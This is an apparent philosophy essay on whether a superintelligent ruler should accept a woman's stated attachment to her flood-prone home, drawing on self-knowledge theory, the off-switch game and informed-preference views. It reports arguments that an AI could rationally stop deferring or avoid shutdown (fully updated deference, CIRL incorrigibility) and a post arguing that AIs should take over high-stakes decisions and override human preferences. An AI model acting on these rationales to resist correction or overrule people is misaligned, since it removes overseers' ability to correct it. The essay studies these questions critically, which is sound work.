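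Carruthers goes further in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, arguing that people use a single mental faculty to interpret everyone's thoughts, including their own. In his view, this faculty relies only on sensory information, such as what people do and say and, in one's own case, inner speech and mental images. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists ask students to write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. They lead some students to think they have little choice, and have others sign a statement that they are writing freely. Afterwards, the students who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition to the rise, or even support for it, while the other students' reports don't change.

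The two groups write equally good essays, so the free choosers haven't found better arguments. If the questionnaire first asks how important the issue is, the free choosers say it hardly matters, and then report the same opposition as before. Carruthers argues that they see themselves as having freely done something bad, feel uncomfortable, and choose whichever available answer relieves the discomfort. They then take that answer to be what they think. If they could see directly that they still opposed the rise, they would know they were lying and should feel worse.

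Something similar could have happened to Mara. She has turned down two good offers for the house, and a very strong attachment would make those refusals look sensible. She may have answered 6 partly because she needed a good explanation. According to Carruthers, she wouldn't notice this, because people's mindreading faculty has a built-in assumption that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it. People hardly ever stop to wonder what they themselves meant, as they sometimes do with a stranger.

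A critic who replied to Carruthers's essay pointed out that hardly anyone denies self-knowledge can go wrong. The experiments would show that people have no advantage in knowing themselves only if people made as many mistakes about themselves as about others. The critic also asked how anyone could learn that her inner speech expresses her beliefs unless she had another way to check what she believed. These are good objections to the claim that people are always interpreting themselves. Some philosophers therefore say that people sometimes know their thoughts directly and sometimes interpret themselves, though Carruthers answers that nobody has explained when each happens. Mara would still have a problem under that compromise, because interpreting herself would feel to her just like knowing directly.

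If people do interpret themselves, a better interpreter with more data could know them better than they know themselves. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a modest version, in which a person trains a language model on her writing, conversations and records of her behaviour, then uses it to learn what she seems to value. They note that close friends already notice habits we miss in ourselves. They were unsure whether the idea would work, and they meant the model only to advise, but a superintelligent ruler could do the same with far more data.

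Mara would still have evidence that the ruler lacks, namely her own equivalents of Katherine's memories and pangs, but she could describe them to the ruler. If she is the best witness to her attachment, the ruler should ask her for the figure. If she is an interpreter, the ruler might do better to ask what she feels when she pictures the empty house and do the interpreting itself, much as a doctor pays more attention to a patient's account of where it hurts than to the patient's diagnosis.

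### How much weight an avowal gets

Whichever account is right, the ruler has two estimates of Mara's attachment, its own 3 and her 6, and it can combine them. Let *r* be the typical size of the ruler's error and *m* the typical size of hers (strictly, the standard deviations). The square of each is its variance. If both are honest, neither leans systematically high or low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination weights each figure by the other's variance:

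combined estimate = (*m*² × 3 + *r*² × 6) ÷ (*m*² + *r*²)

If both typically err by 1, the two figures count equally and the answer is 4.5. That is more than the expected flood loss of 4, so Mara stays. If the ruler's typical error falls to 0.3 while hers remains 1, the answer becomes (3 + 0.54) ÷ 1.09, or about 3.25, and she has to move. Her avowal is the same, and just as sincere and accurate, but the result changes because the ruler has become better at reading her.

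The table keeps Mara's typical error at 1 and varies the ruler's. The last column shows how strong an attachment she would have to report for the combined estimate to reach 4.

| Ruler's typical error | Weight on Mara's figure | Combined estimate | Result | Report needed to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 5.4 | stays | 4.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.5 | stays | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.6 | moves | 8 |
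| 0.3 | 8% | 3.25 | moves | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.03 | moves | 104 |

If the ruler's typical error is less than about 0.7 times hers, reporting a 6 no longer saves the house. She might be tempted to say 15 instead, but a ruler that expected people to exaggerate would give their figures even less weight, and honest citizens would lose too.

The weight on Mara's figure depends on the ratio between the two errors, so the best-witness view can protect her very well if it is true. If her typical error were only 0.1 and the ruler's were 0.3, her figure would get 90% of the weight and the combined estimate would be 5.7. The ruler would use the same formula under either view of self-knowledge, but the views differ on how large *m* is and whether *r* could ever fall below it.

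The calculation changes if the errors are related, as they may well be. The ruler probably learned about Mara partly from her own diaries. If she romanticises the house in them, her 6 is too high and the ruler's 3 may be too high as well. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the weight on her figure becomes:

(*r*² − ρ*rm*) ÷ (*r*² + *m*² − 2ρ*rm*)

When she and the ruler both typically err by 1, her weight is still one half and she still stays, although the combined estimate is less certain than it would be with two independent estimates. When the ruler typically errs by 0.3 and she errs by 1, a correlation of only 0.3 between their errors reduces her weight to zero. At a correlation of 0.5 her weight is negative, so her report of 6 lowers the combined estimate to about 2.8. This follows from the assumption that they tend to err in the same direction and that her errors are larger,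 so a very high figure from her suggests that the ruler's estimate is a little too high as well.

If the ruler's typical error is 0.3 and Mara's is 1, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, their estimates should differ by 3 or more only about once in 250 cases. A gap that large is a reason to suspect that the assumed errors are wrong. Perhaps the ruler has mistaken what Mara cares about and has never considered her brother next door. It should therefore look for what it might have missed before averaging the two figures. But a ruler with a million citizens would expect about 4,000 gaps of this size by chance, and it might treat Mara's as one of those.

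### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied the same question with assistance games, models in which an AI tries to get a person what she wants but has to learn what that is from her behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses one of these models to study when such an AI would let the person stop it.

The AI is considering some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Call the action's value to her *U*, and count being switched off as 0. The person knows *U*, and the AI has only a range of guesses. If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. By waiting rather than taking the best step it can on its own, the AI gains on average:

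E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E stands for the average over the AI's guesses, and max picks the larger of two numbers.

Suppose the ruler in the game is deciding whether to move Mara, and it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the move is worth +2 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −2. If it moves her without asking, the average result is 1.2 minus 0.8, or 0.4. If it waits for her answer, she agrees in the good case and refuses in the bad one, which leaves her at 0, so the average is 0.6 times 2, or 1.2. Waiting therefore gains 0.8. If the ruler is 95% sure that the move is good for her, acting at once yields 1.8 and waiting yields 1.9, a gain of only 0.1.

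Nobody has to force the ruler to wait. As long as it has any doubt about the sign of *U* and trusts her to choose well, letting her decide serves its own goal better. But the gain falls towards zero as the doubt disappears. The game also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting. If the delay and staff time for a hearing lowered the payoff by 0.2, the ruler would hold one when it was 60% sure and skip it at 95%.

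Designers can't keep the gain high by making the AI permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with more doubt than the evidence warrants serves the person worse, and that the loss grows with the number of options the AI can choose from, which for a ruler is very large.

### When the person can be wrong

We can hardly expect anyone to be perfectly rational when deciding about her home. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. Mara is more rational than a toddler, but she might still misjudge what she wants, for the reasons Carruthers gives or for more ordinary ones.

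Suppose Mara makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the move is good or bad for her. Each wrong choice lowers the payoff by 2, so letting her decide yields 0.2 less on average than if she never made mistakes. The gain from waiting drops from 0.8 to 0.6 when the ruler is 60% sure, and from 0.1 to a loss of 0.1 when it is 95% sure. In this simple version, the ruler does better by giving Mara the last word only if she is wrong less often than it would be. She already had to meet that standard for her challenge to succeed as a claim to knowledge.

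Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that an AI can do better by not asking people what they want, even if they rarely answer wrongly. In his example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. By its estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. People misreport their preferences for many reasons, including politeness and self-deception, so 1.2% is a low threshold.

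Neth also distinguishes listening to someone from letting her decide. An AI that follows the usual rules for learning and choosing never expects to lose by listening if listening is free, because it can still do what it thinks best afterwards. If Alice's answers mislead 2% of the time, the assistant can listen to her but will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth notes that an AI built to be especially wary of bad outcomes may choose not to listen at all, since evidence can mislead.

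The same thing can happen to Mara. Suppose the ruler is 95% sure that the move is good for her, and she refuses. Since she errs 10% of the time, her refusal lowers its confidence to about 68%, and it still moves her. The ruler sincerely considers what she says, but if every citizen's case is like hers, hearings never change its decisions.

Letting a ruler override people can be good for them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in a simplified model that when a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that works out what she wants from her orders can serve her better than one that simply obeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

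This result depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys a person less than it should if its model leaves out something she cares about. A ruler has this problem if it can only represent Mara as caring about comfort, safety and money. A dry flat beats her house on all three, so the ruler will favour moving however it weighs them. It will treat her refusals as errors, however often she repeats them, because its model leaves out her brother. A robot whose model includes irrelevant considerations tends to obey more than it needs to, which is a safer mistake. Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect when a model leaves something out. A robot using one common learning method should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it would disobey that order, its model may be missing something.

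*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a somewhat different model. When the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their game is limited because the person's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. A ruler does have other sources, including Mara's letters, her purchases and thirty years of her choices.

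*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation MIRI, turns this into a general objection. Suppose an AI lets people stop it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. It would do even better to learn that from them and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and no longer has a reason to defer. An AI that expects this also has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime.

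Designers can't prevent this by giving the AI a goal that it can't learn about by watching people, because the AI would then have no reason to care when people reach for the switch. If people's behaviour does carry information about the goal, the AI can learn all of it.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the danger with an AI that wrongly concludes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. People try to switch it off, reminding it that it doesn't yet know which colour they like. It asks, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. Likewise, a ruler that wrongly thought Mara loved the building itself might ask what colour she wanted the porch, then build a perfect copy miles from her brother.

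The post includes replies from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the designers of the off-switch game. Russell says that an AI should begin with weak assumptions about what people want and learn gradually. It should never become certain of something false, and while it can still learn, it will act cautiously and ask permission. He says the paperclip AI could go so wrong only if somebody had built it to give every other human goal a probability of zero. He adds that small errors needn't matter much. If the AI's idea of what a person wants is off by 0.1%, she still gets at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than she could achieve alone.

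Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops asking when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. Its best guess at that point may be far from what people value. Alexander thinks Russell's argument works unless an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's does.

Even a ruler that means well can be wrong about what Mara values. If Russell is right, the ruler will understand her by the time it stops treating what she says as evidence, so she loses little. If Yudkowsky is right, it may stop while it is still badly wrong about her. Mara would find it hard to tell which had happened, because in both cases the ruler hears her out, explains itself and moves her.

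*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which errors in an AI's model of what is valuable remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small part of the program works correctly and has been checked by people. For Mara, that would mean a veto that holds even when the ruler is sure she is mistaken. Such a veto might be wise, but the value of her avowal as evidence can't justify it in those cases, because the ruler has already weighed that evidence and found it too weak.

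### How the protection shrinks

If self-reports are evidence about preferences, what Mara says she wants gives her real protection against a new ruler that knows little about her. Her report can change the ruler's estimate of her preferences, and it gives the ruler a reason of its own to let her decide. Both effects weaken as the ruler learns more about her.

They needn't disappear altogether, because people change. Giubilini and colleagues stress that experience keeps altering what people value, so even an excellent estimate goes out of date. Suppose the ruler last studied Mara before a hard winter in which her neighbours looked after her, and her attachment may have shifted by about 1 since then. The ruler's typical error rises from 0.3 to a little over 1. Her figure again gets about half the weight, the combined estimate is about 4.6, and she stays. If the ruler watched her continuously,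 its estimate would be less out of date.

The protection also depends on the ruler's opinion of its own accuracy. If it believes its typical error is 0.3 when it is really 1, it will arrive at 3.25 instead of 4.5 and move a woman who ought to stay. She can protest, but it will give her protest the same 8% weight. It could discover its overconfidence by comparing its estimates with how people feel years after they move, as long as it doesn't attribute their regrets to error too.

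## The view that informed preferences are what count

So far Mara and the ruler have disagreed about how strongly she wants to stay. But the ruler could accept her figure of 6 and still move her, arguing that she would want something else if she knew what it knows. On this view, a good ruler serves people's informed preferences, meaning what they would want with full information and sound reasoning.

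When we help people, we often go by what they would want if they knew the facts. Suppose Mara has a bad cough and asks a visitor to pass her the brown bottle. The visitor can see that the brown bottle holds wood polish and that the medicine is in the green one. Handing her the polish would not be doing what she wants. She wants the medicine, and she asked for the brown bottle only because she thought the medicine was in it. The general reason, given by Sobel (2009) in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, is that when someone wants a thing because of a false picture of it, her desire is in a sense for the thing as she imagines it, not as it is.

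### Railton's better-informed self

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defines what is good for a person, A, by imagining A+, who is the same person with complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited imagination and no faults in her reasoning about means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find herself in A's place. Railton uses what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ would want for herself, because someone who knew everything would have different needs. A+ wouldn't want any more information, for instance, though information might do A a lot of good.

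Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but would still want him to want them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state, happens to want clear fluids, and recovers. Railton says Tad did better because his wants fitted his interests better than Lonnie's did.

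Facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks make the fluids good for him, not the opinion of Lonnie-Plus, who merely responds to those facts. A superintelligent ruler could therefore skip the imaginary adviser and study the facts directly, which is where it has its greatest advantage. But Railton was defining what is good for a person, and did not argue that anyone may force it on her.

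The philosopher David Enoch asked why someone who thinks that people's desires make things good should prefer improved desires to actual ones. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it did, any reading would be right and checking would be pointless. Enoch concluded that improving desires makes sense only if desires are a guide to a good that doesn't depend on them. In that case the ruler would be telling Mara what is good for her regardless of what she wants.

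Sobel replies that the improvements do serve to get independent facts right, but these are facts about what each option would be like. The organisers of an ice-cream tasting have tasters cleanse their palates between flavours so that each taster gets an accurate impression, and they needn't believe there is a correct favourite to do this. This is a good answer about taste, and it leaves the verdict to the taster's own liking.

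### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to superintelligence. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, and Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which he wants B. He proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out the volition of humankind. It would ask what people would want under these conditions:

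- They "knew more". Fred would ask for box B.
- They "thought faster". Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They "were more the people we wished we were". Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition doesn't include the murder.
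- They "had grown up farther together". The AI would model how people influence one another, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act where the results for different people agree. It would also use the method to work out how people would want their wishes extrapolated, and rewrite the method if they would prefer a different one.

Yudkowsky named three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. "Spread" means that the AI can't predict what a person would want. "Muddle" means that the person's wants conflict, as when she would complain whether or not she got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. The distance is short if Mara agrees to leave once the ruler tells her that her cellar wall is about to collapse. It is long if a Mara with centuries of learning would want a life that the present Mara finds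 incomprehensible. He suggested that such distant selves should have far more power to prevent things than to demand them. He also hoped for a few general rules instead of control over every detail of people's lives. That would probably rule out an order to one woman about her house. By the time he published, however, he regarded these limits as guesses about what people would choose, no longer as parts of the starting design.

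Yudkowsky thought that "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter between friends, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of meddling. He did not extend this rule to superintelligence. He called it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, and he guessed that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would hurt them, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. Mara would therefore have no chance to argue her case to the AI. But he also denied that the AI's conclusions would have moral authority, and said he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match them. As one check, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI started and answer yes or no.

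### What becomes of Mara's challenge

Suppose 4 units of Mara's attachment come from living among neighbours she has known for decades, and 2 from the house itself. She expects the neighbours to stay, but the ruler knows they have all arranged to leave by spring. Without them her attachment would be 2, which is less than the expected flood loss of 4, so she has to move. Her complaint that the true figure is 6 is correct, and the ruler can agree without changing its decision. They now disagree only about whether the neighbours are leaving, so her challenge about values has become one about facts, which she will win only if she knows something the ruler doesn't.

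Correcting a derived preference can also help the challenger. Mara might put her attachment at only 3 because she expects to make friends quickly in the new block, although most people who moved there are lonely. If knowing this would raise her figure to 5, a ruler that served informed preferences would let her stay, whereas one that took her at her word would move her.

A person could still want some things for their own sake after every such correction. A+ reasons perfectly about means, but that reasoning doesn't give her ends. Railton thought that different things could be intrinsically good for different people, and that some people might need things the rest of us find unappetising. A fully informed Mara might still want to live by the river for the rest of her life, despite the floods.

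Full information could change that wish too, because it includes what things are like as well as what they lead to. Sobel's example is someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. Mara has never lived in a dry flat, and she might love it too. Sobel also discusses Donald Hubin's narrower view, on which information corrects beliefs about means but doesn't change what a person wants for its own sake. On Hubin's view, the ruler could tell Mara about the neighbours, but it couldn't count a love of flats that she doesn't yet have.

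If the ruler does count it, Mara can no longer rely on her own statement of what she wants. "I would want to stay if I knew everything" is a prediction about a fully informed Mara, who doesn't exist, and the ruler can make that prediction better than she can.

She can check some of the ruler's forecasts. If it says she would leave because her neighbours are going, she can ask them, but she has nobody to ask whether she would come to love the flat. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) draws this contrast with two examples. In the first, a man is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin. Someone can show him evidence that it is petrol, and he already wants to stay alive. In the second, the only ice cream a man has tried is chocolate, and he hears that his informed self wants him to have vanilla. Nothing he already wants gives him a reason to believe that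 this advice is justified.

That seems too strict for everyday life. As Sobel points out, people happily ask locals which restaurants are good. They can also test the answer by eating there. Mara could similarly spend a month in the flat while the ruler kept her house ready. Such a trial is probably the best check she could get, though a month wouldn't tell her much about the tenth year.

### Whether there is one informed Mara

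To compare whole lives, an informed self would have to know what living each one is like. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this about all the lives open to her. Someone who has had many first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Likewise, if Mara knew what living in the city was like, she would lose the outlook of someone who had never left the valley. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a similar objection in 1995.

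Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, describes two ways round this problem. The informed self could live all the lives in turn and remember them, but the earlier lives would affect how it experienced the later ones. Or it could forget each life before starting the next, but then its verdicts at different times might conflict. Gwern answers that these objections succeed only if the informed self must never make a mistake. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives roughly, two at a time, as people compare ice-cream flavours. A reader of Gwern's outline suggested that where well-informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better, neither is better for the person.

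Rough comparisons would often be enough for a ruler. If nearly every well-informed version of Mara would leave a house with a collapsing wall, the ruler can say with some confidence that she would want to go. But if only 55 in 100 would leave, it can't honestly tell her what she "would want".

Rosati also doubted that an informed self could speak for the actual person. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves difficult theorems. That love has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good. Railton would ask what the informed self wants the labourer to want, but Shemmer replies that we still don't know what standard the informed self would use. The informed self might even want the labourer to suffer.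 Requiring the informed self to wish him well doesn't solve the problem, because the theory would then use his good to define his good.

Sobel thinks the worry about connection is exaggerated. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits her even though she doesn't want it yet. Rosati also objects that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so can't deal with questions about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers that people's ideals are among their motives.

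According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allowed that an informed self could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person want a better-informed view. This is a sensible test for Mara's case. She should listen to an informed self who warns her about the cellar wall, because she already cares about her safety, but she could fairly ignore one who finds the valley dull after fifty imaginary years in Vienna.

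### The order in which information arrives

People can often predict how one new fact would change what someone wants. Railton suggested that many such small changes might add up to a complete account of what A+ would want, if their order makes no difference. He admitted that this was a big "if".

Suppose Mara doesn't know that her great-grandfather took her house from a family he had ruined, or that her grandmother hid refugees in its cellar. If she hears about the refugees first, she may come to see herself as the keeper of the house, and take what her great-grandfather did as a reason to stay and make amends. If she hears about the ruined family first, she may be ashamed of the house and start letting it go, and learning about the refugees later may not change her mind. She ends up with the same information either way and makes no mistake in reasoning.

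The ruler would also have to decide what else to improve. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions extra willpower, empathy and dispassion as possibilities. Mara might give up the house if she were more dispassionate, but stay for her brother's sake if she were more empathetic.

Yudkowsky's notion of spread offers a partial answer. If the result depends on the order, the AI should treat it as unpredictable and leave the choice open until people make it themselves. That would help Mara, provided the ruler tried many orders and told her honestly that the results differed.

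### Choices that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is a standard example. A person facing such a choice can't simply consult her current preferences, because she may have different ones afterwards.

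Moving might do this to Mara. Suppose she values the house at 6 now, but after five years in the flat she would value it at 2 and be glad she had left. Her present preference outweighs the expected flood loss of 4, but her later one would not.

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI can't make choices like this rational, even if it draws the right conclusions from all the available data, because the data needed to predict the choices' value don't exist. This may underrate what a ruler could predict from records of thousands of people much like Mara who moved. But the ruler couldn't determine from those records whether to go by her preferences before or after the move.

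*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* proposes judging a life by how a person feels about it while she is leading it, and ignoring how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. The ruler would then compare how Mara would feel about the flat while living there with how she would feel about the house if she stayed. Her present preference between the two wouldn't decide which is better for her, so her challenge would lose most of its force. People who adapt easily would have the least protection, because the ruler could move them almost anywhere and expect them to be content.

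### Keeping to present values or following them

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, finds a related problem in AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would model both the user as she is and the person she hopes to become, and suggest how she could become that person. But her hopes will change. The adviser could hold her to the values she began with ("drop anchor"), even if she has outgrown them, or it could follow each change ("chase the horizon"), at the risk of mistaking moments of weakness for new convictions.

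Perhaps Mara told the ruler ten years ago that she wanted to be less tied to the past. Her refusal to leave could mean that she has given up that aim or that she is failing to live up to it. Lang would have the adviser reason with her about the mismatch and look for strong reasons before accepting a radical change. The adviser would have more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for her. But Lang has in mind products that people choose to use. A ruler still has to decide whether to move Mara after the conversation, even if she is unpersuaded.

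*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change and conflict across contexts, and that people may be unable to put all their values on one scale. Mara could use the last point to object that the ruler was wrong to measure her family's past and her repair bills in the same units, whatever number it gave her.

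They also cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Even a method that favours simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as the theory that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. A ruler that treats some of Mara's choices as mistakes therefore relies on assumptions that her behaviour alone can't confirm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI follow standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Citizens might agree, for example, that the ruler may move people only after a month's trial in the new home. Mara could then object that she never had her month, which is far easier to establish than what an imaginary Mara would want. However, the proposal is for many AI systems under different standards, which is nearly the opposite of a single ruler in charge of everything.

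### Handing decisions to wiser machines

Some writers would give people's present wishes much less weight. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, reason better and act faster. These AIs would reflect on moral questions and change their values when they found good reasons to. People would first need strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, and would need to see them do well with less important decisions, such as running a company.

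One objection is that people might dislike the results. The blogger replies that on many views, what is valuable is what people would want after ideal reflection, and that knowing you would pursue something if you were wiser gives you a reason to pursue it now. This assumes that the wiser self's preferences have authority for the actual person, which Rosati doubted. The blogger also goes further than Railton, saying that if what people want conflicts with what is objectively valuable, they should choose what is valuable, so even Mara's informed preferences could be overridden.

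The blogger also suggests a deal in which human values govern the region of space around us, including Mara's house, and AIs pursue the greatest value far away. But the blogger expects that people who learned what they ought to do would often not care, and sees this as a reason to hand over control. Anyone who thinks that advice must persuade people before it can bind them would see it as a reason not to.

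### Requiring the actual person's agreement

One compromise lets informed preferences override what a person says she wants only if she endorses them herself. Shemmer reaches a similar position. He finds only one version of Railton's theory coherent, in which a person's informed self may want something for her only if it would be rational for her to adopt that desire when she learns of the advice. There must be a justification that she, or someone she could reasonably trust, could understand.

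Shemmer thinks this version fits badly with ordinary ideas of what is good for people, because it leaves out the vanilla ice cream that the man would have loved. That is a serious fault in a theory of well-being, but it matters less in a rule about when a ruler may overrule someone, since the ruler can still offer the man the ice cream.

Actual agreement shouldn't be all that counts, because a man who insisted that his petrol was gin would then be free to drink it. It would be more sensible to divide the question between the ruler and Mara. The ruler could settle whether the neighbours are leaving, using evidence that Mara or someone she trusts can check. Mara would have the last word on how much the house matters to her if they are.

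Suppose Mara visits the neighbours and finds that they are leaving. The ruler predicted that her attachment would then fall to 2. After thinking about it for a week, she says 5, because she wants to keep the place going even if she is the last one there. Five is more than 4, so she stays. If only fully informed preferences counted, the ruler could answer that she still lacks thousands of facts and would say 2 if she had them all. Under the compromise, the ruler has to tell her which fact would change her mind, show her that it is true and ask her again.

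This lets Mara win a challenge without out-arguing the ruler, because "I want to stay" again describes her present attitude. But she has to give up wishes that rest on mistakes she can see for herself. Citizens would also need a limit on how often the ruler could return with another fact. And her endorsement would mean little if the ruler had obtained it by changing what she wants instead of informing her.

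## The view that stating a value is partly deciding it

Mara thought for a week before she said her attachment to the house would be 5 without the neighbours. If she spent the week searching her mind for a figure that was already there, the ruler might have found it before she did. Agentialists think she spent at least part of the week making up her mind. If so, part of what the ruler was trying to find out did not exist until she had finished.

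### Answering by looking outward

Agentialists often start from a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and alliances, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. You don't search your mind for a belief. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because you look through your belief to whatever it is about.

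People can use this method only on themselves. If Mara thinks about the river and concludes that it will flood, she can also conclude that she believes it will flood. The ruler can reach the same conclusion about the river without learning anything about what Mara believes. The method also seems to work for intentions. When her brother asks whether she is going to stay, she answers by thinking about whether to stay.

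Some philosophers regard this method as just a reliable way of finding out what one believes. Alex Byrne, for instance, describes it as an inference from "it will flood" to "I believe it will flood". The inference can't go wrong, because nobody draws a conclusion from a premise she doesn't believe. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that the method works because thinking about the question settles what the person believes.

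Moran distinguished two stances people can take towards themselves. In the theoretical stance, a person treats her own attitudes as facts to discover or predict, as she might a stranger's. Mara takes this stance if she thinks "I turned down the last two offers, so I'll probably turn down the next one." In the deliberative stance, a person asks what to believe or do, and her answer settles what she believes or intends. Mara takes this stance if she asks whether the house is worth the floods.

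Moran borrows Sartre's example of a gambler who has concluded that he should quit. The gambler then studies his own psychology to predict whether he will. He may have excellent evidence, since he has broken such resolutions before. But as long as he treats quitting as an open question, he is not standing by his decision. "I will quit" can be a forecast or a resolution, and if he gambles again, he deserves blame for letting himself down only if he meant it as a resolution.

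Moran also argued that people have a right to answer questions about their beliefs in this way. People can't deliberate without assuming that their deliberation shapes what they end up believing, so they are entitled to that assumption, and with it to the transparency method. Tyler Burge argued that people have a duty to keep their beliefs in line with the evidence. They can't do this without relying on judgements about what they believe, so they are entitled to rely on those judgements. These arguments show at most that Mara may trust her own answer, not that the ruler must trust it.

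### Perfect self-telepathy

Moran imagines a woman with a kind of telepathy aimed at her own mind, a case that Jongepier and Strijbos (2015) discuss in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on self-knowledge. The woman has complete and accurate information about her mental states, and she doesn't have to infer it from anything. Moran thinks she still lacks something, because she could know that she has an attitude without endorsing it. Jane Heal, discussing Moran, describes someone who makes extremely reliable psychoanalytic diagnoses of herself without conscious thought. Such a person might announce that she resents her sister, as she might report a neighbour's resentment, while thinking that her sister has done nothing wrong.

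Suppose the ruler gives Mara a screen that always displays her attitudes correctly, and it shows "attachment to house: 3". She can still ask whether the house deserves more attachment than that. If thinking about it leads her to care more, the number will rise. She can't use the screen to answer her question, because what it displays depends partly on her answer.

Doyle (2019), in *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind*, thinks there is something second-rate about taking another person's word for one's own attitudes when those attitudes respond to reasons. His reason is that knowing them in the first-personal way includes making sense of them from one's own point of view. If Mara just copied the 3 from the screen, she couldn't explain what about the house made her value it that much.

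In *Better than they know themselves?*, Razinsky (2023) argues that what algorithms know about people differs in kind from self-understanding. People care about what happens to them and keep interpreting it, whereas an algorithm has only data. Razinsky accepts that self-understanding is partial and biased and that algorithms can outperform it, but thinks these failings are part of being a subject. That may be right, but it wouldn't help Mara much at a hearing, because the ruler can be right that the figure is 3 without understanding her house as she does. Moran's argument would help her more because it implies that her thinking can change the figure.

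### Commitments and urges

Some agentialists think the word "desire" covers two different things. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, uses the example of wanting to smoke a cigarette, which could be an urge or a commitment, meaning something the person thinks she ought to do. If she never acted on a supposed urge, even in suitable conditions, we would doubt that she had it. A commitment can survive frequent failures to act on it, as long as she is prepared to try to do better.

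Bilgrami concludes that people must know their own commitments, because nobody can try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know about. He also holds that a person who believes she has a commitment does have it. He doesn't make either claim about urges in general.

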